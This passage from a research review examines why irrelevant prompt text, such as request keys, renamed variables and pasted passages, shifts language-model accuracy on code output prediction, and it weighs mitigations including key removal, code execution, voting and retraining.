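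The strings had no relation to the examples, and Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't understand why the method works. One of their guesses is that a fixed string helps the model settle on one idea at the start instead of keeping several open. Longer strings gave more variety.

Output prediction is different because only one answer is correct, so variety can only hurt a model that would already answer correctly. Ordinary models also haven't been trained with seed-conditioning. Their training data contains many hashes and request IDs, but those strings are usually unrelated to the text that follows. Seed-conditioning therefore shows that keys could influence a model's choice between answers, but it doesn't show that they do in models people use today.

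### Names and comments as shortcuts

A model that relies on names and comments should do worse when someone removes or falsifies them, and the renaming experiments largely support this. Losing a name like `minimumCost` lowered accuracy more than losing the generic name `f`, and false comments usually lowered it more than useless code did. If this explanation is right, a random key should have almost no effect, because it neither adds nor removes clues.

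A readable label is slightly different because a model might mistake part of it for relevant information. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added irrelevant statements to mathematics problems. On problems that took five reasoning steps, the share of steps that Grok-3-Beta got right fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen. The added statements did more harm in problems with more steps. The number in `Ticket PAY-4821` could in principle distract a model in the same way, but it looks much less like part of the problem.

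Shortcuts are a good explanation for most of the renaming results but not for the pseudo-word results, because they can't explain why a pseudo-word like `grfogdm` changes an answer about a football team.

### Recall of benchmark questions

A model that has memorised a question may fail to recognise it after a superficial change to the prompt. If so, such changes should lower accuracy on published questions but not on new questions of the same difficulty.

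Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, use sensitivity to small changes as a sign of memorisation. They tested eight open models on 19 sets of programming tasks. For tasks that start from code, such as repairing a bug or writing tests, they replaced more and more of the variable names with random ones. For tasks that start from a description, they paraphrased the description. They measured performance on the original and five increasingly altered versions, and took the largest drop between consecutive versions as the sensitivity score.

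Sensitivity was below 0.3 for summarising code and between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. StarCoder's sensitivity reached about 0.8 on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, and Djiré and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of them. Sensitivity was unexpectedly low on two benchmarks that many researchers think have leaked into training data. It was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes.

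Memorisation is hard to tell from chance with this measure, because it takes the largest of five drops. If each answer either passed or failed, and a model passed half the time whatever the names were, the largest drop would average about 0.5 with three answers per version. The low sampling temperature of 0.3 should make such uncertainty less common, but a high score may still mean only that a task is hard for the model.

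Low sensitivity scores are ambiguous too, since a model that calls every program vulnerable would score zero. Djiré and colleagues also point out that a model may tolerate small changes to an example because it saw many copies of it in training. They acknowledge that high scores can come from gaps in a model's knowledge as well as from memorisation.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o to write solutions to 1,191 LeetCode problems. Among the medium and hard problems, it did worse on those that LeetCode had added more recently, which are less likely to be in its training data. This would be expected if GPT-4o were recalling solutions from training, but newer problems may also be harder than older ones with the same difficulty label.

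They then took the 750 problems that GPT-4o had solved and replaced one keyword in each with a synonym. It solved 93% of them, and 91% when they replaced two or three words. The starting score was 100% only because they had selected solved problems, and GPT-4o would probably have failed some of these on a second attempt even with the original wording. For example, a problem that it solves nine times out of ten would usually be selected, but GPT-4o would then fail it in one rerun out of ten. Without a rerun of the original prompts, it's unclear how much of the 7-point drop the synonyms caused.

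Some models do recall benchmark problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models, which have had no chat training, keep writing after they answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval problems word for word, along with the published solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%. None of these problems was in the prompt. The study didn't test CRUXEval or LiveCodeBench.

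A key probably wouldn't disturb recall much. In the example the study prints, the prompt gives a few solved problems from the start of HumanEval and then jumps to number 66. The model solved 66 and went on to recite 67 to 70, even though the text before 66 differed from the benchmark's. A key also changes only the text before a problem. Renaming should disturb recall more, because it changes the memorised text itself.

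### Noise and misread replies

Some of the apparent changes in accuracy come from how researchers measure it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt wordings. Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored answers by the probability the model gave to each option. When they used another model to judge whether the replies were correct, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to 0.5.

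They conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. That seems right for average scores, but their data show that answers to individual questions still changed with the wording. Human graders checked replies to 300 questions, and only 73% of the questions had replies that were all right or all wrong across the 12 wordings. The share was 52% for graduate-level science and 68% for mathematics. The models always picked their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

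Scoring errors are less likely in output prediction, because running an assertion accepts any correct way of writing the value. Similarly, Hua and colleagues found that in mathematics, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as a model acting as judge did. A key could still disrupt the format of a reply, though.

Noise can't be the whole explanation either, because instability remained in the pseudo-word experiments after the researchers subtracted the noise floor. But noise is the first explanation to consider for a small effect in a single run of CRUXEval.

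### Removing keys and standardising names

The simplest way to prevent a key from affecting accuracy is to delete it before the prompt reaches the model. This restores the plain prompt, so no experiment is needed to show that it works. Deleting the key costs almost nothing and may save money by letting the provider reuse stored computation. Engineers who need the key to trace a request can keep it in their own records.

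Useless strings can be hard to tell from useful ones. A program that checks passwords may compare a hash with a stored value, and deleting the hash would make the question impossible to answer. It is safer for the software that adds a key to leave it out of the prompt than for a filter to remove random-looking text afterwards.

Standardising variable names is harder to recommend. Replacing the original names with ones like `v0` and `v1` stops them from affecting the answer, but it also removes any useful information they contained. Neutral names lowered accuracy in CodeCrash, so standardising could make a model's answers more consistent but less accurate. It makes sense mainly when there is reason to think the names are false or deliberately obscured.

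Asking the model to do the cleaning is less reliable. In Face/Off, telling models to replace doubtful names helped somewhat but never restored the original scores.

### Running the program

A model with access to a Python interpreter can run a program to find out what it returns. Comments and the choice of local names don't affect the result, and the key isn't part of the interpreter's input. The model only has to pass on the program correctly and report the result.

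Running code takes time and needs a secure environment, since an unfamiliar program could delete files or never stop. It also fails if part of the program is missing, and it defeats the purpose of a test meant to measure whether the model can work out the answer itself.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested whether using code makes answers in mathematics more consistent, and the results were less encouraging. Kutakh gave 1,000 pairs of school problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, which either reasoned in words, wrote one program, or wrote and ran code step by step. The second problem in each pair had different names and numbers, so the change wasn't purely superficial.

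| Method | Original problems | Changed problems | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Code didn't make the answers steadier, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Many of the 1,000 pairs were variations on the same problems. On one problem about corn and cannoli, the single-program method failed 9 of 11 changed versions, while reasoning in words failed 2. Overall, the single-program method had 13 more answers go from right to wrong than reasoning in words did, and this problem accounts for about half of that difference.

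Kutakh suggests that the model sometimes translated a problem into the wrong program, which the computer then ran correctly. Output prediction doesn't require this translation, because the question already contains the program. The result is therefore a reason for caution when using code to solve problems stated in words, where an irrelevant sentence can end up in the program, but it is little reason to avoid running code that already exists.

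### More reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps can correct a model's first guess when two answers were nearly tied. For the rotation function, a model that writes out `"cde"` and `"ab"` no longer has to choose between two plausible strings. This fits the earlier results, in which more reasoning reduced the accuracy changes but didn't remove them. The extra steps use more tokens and take longer.

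Irrelevant text can also reduce the amount of reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put passages from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science problems. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning shrank by only 16%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.6%. (The paper's largest reduction, 74%, came from an unrelated question earlier in the conversation, not from a passage of text.)

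The models mostly cut back on checking. Qwen3-32B's reasoning became 12% shorter before its first possible answer and 36% shorter after it. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and let the model continue with different amounts of text added in front. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000.

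A 16-character key takes up about 11 tokens, so it should have very little effect of this kind. A long log pasted above a program could have a much larger effect, and asking for more reasoning may then help less than expected. Rodionov and colleagues found that neither special prompts nor extra training on suitable examples did much to solve the problem.

### Voting over several prompts

Another option is to ask the same question in several ways and take the most common answer. If a model independently has a 70% chance of being right on each version, a majority of five will be right 84% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. In the rotation example, the model's chance of being right after the key was 47.5%, so a majority of five would be right only 45% of the time.

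Voting over fresh keys would help if some keys pushed the model's answer to that question one way and some the other. If the average chance of a correct answer were 52.5%, a majority vote of five would be right about 55% of the time. This small gain would take five times as much compute, and deleting the key would take less. Voting also can't correct an effect that all keys share.

Voting across versions of a prompt is more useful for rewordings, because no wording is the obvious one to keep. If several versions use neutral names, their weaker answers could outvote the one that benefited from an informative name. A split vote is still useful because it shows the user that the answer depends on the wording.

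### Changing the model

Developers could train a model on several copies of each question, each with a different key but the same correct answer. Training would then not reward the model for letting the key affect its answer. The answer must stay the same across copies because, in seed-conditioning, models trained on random strings followed by varied outputs learned to vary their outputs with the string.

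This requires access to the model and more training, and it may not help with kinds of text that the training left out. In Face/Off, such training slightly worsened summaries of ordinary code. A model could also learn to ignore too much, such as a hash that the program needs, so the training data has to include similar-looking changes that do alter the answer.

A more targeted approach changes the model's attention directly. Transformers divide attention among many parallel units called heads. Niu and colleagues linked contextual entrainment to 3–10% of heads, and switching these off largely removed the effect. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) instead strengthens attention to relevant text in selected heads.

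Both methods need access to the model's internal computations, which users of commercial models don't have. They may also need separate work for each kind of question. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that if each type of fact has its own heads, each type would need a new search.

Switching off copying could be especially harmful for code. To answer `"cdeab"`, a model has to copy every letter from the input in the prompt, and it may use some of the same heads to do so. Anyone who tries this on output prediction should first check that accuracy on the plain questions doesn't fall.
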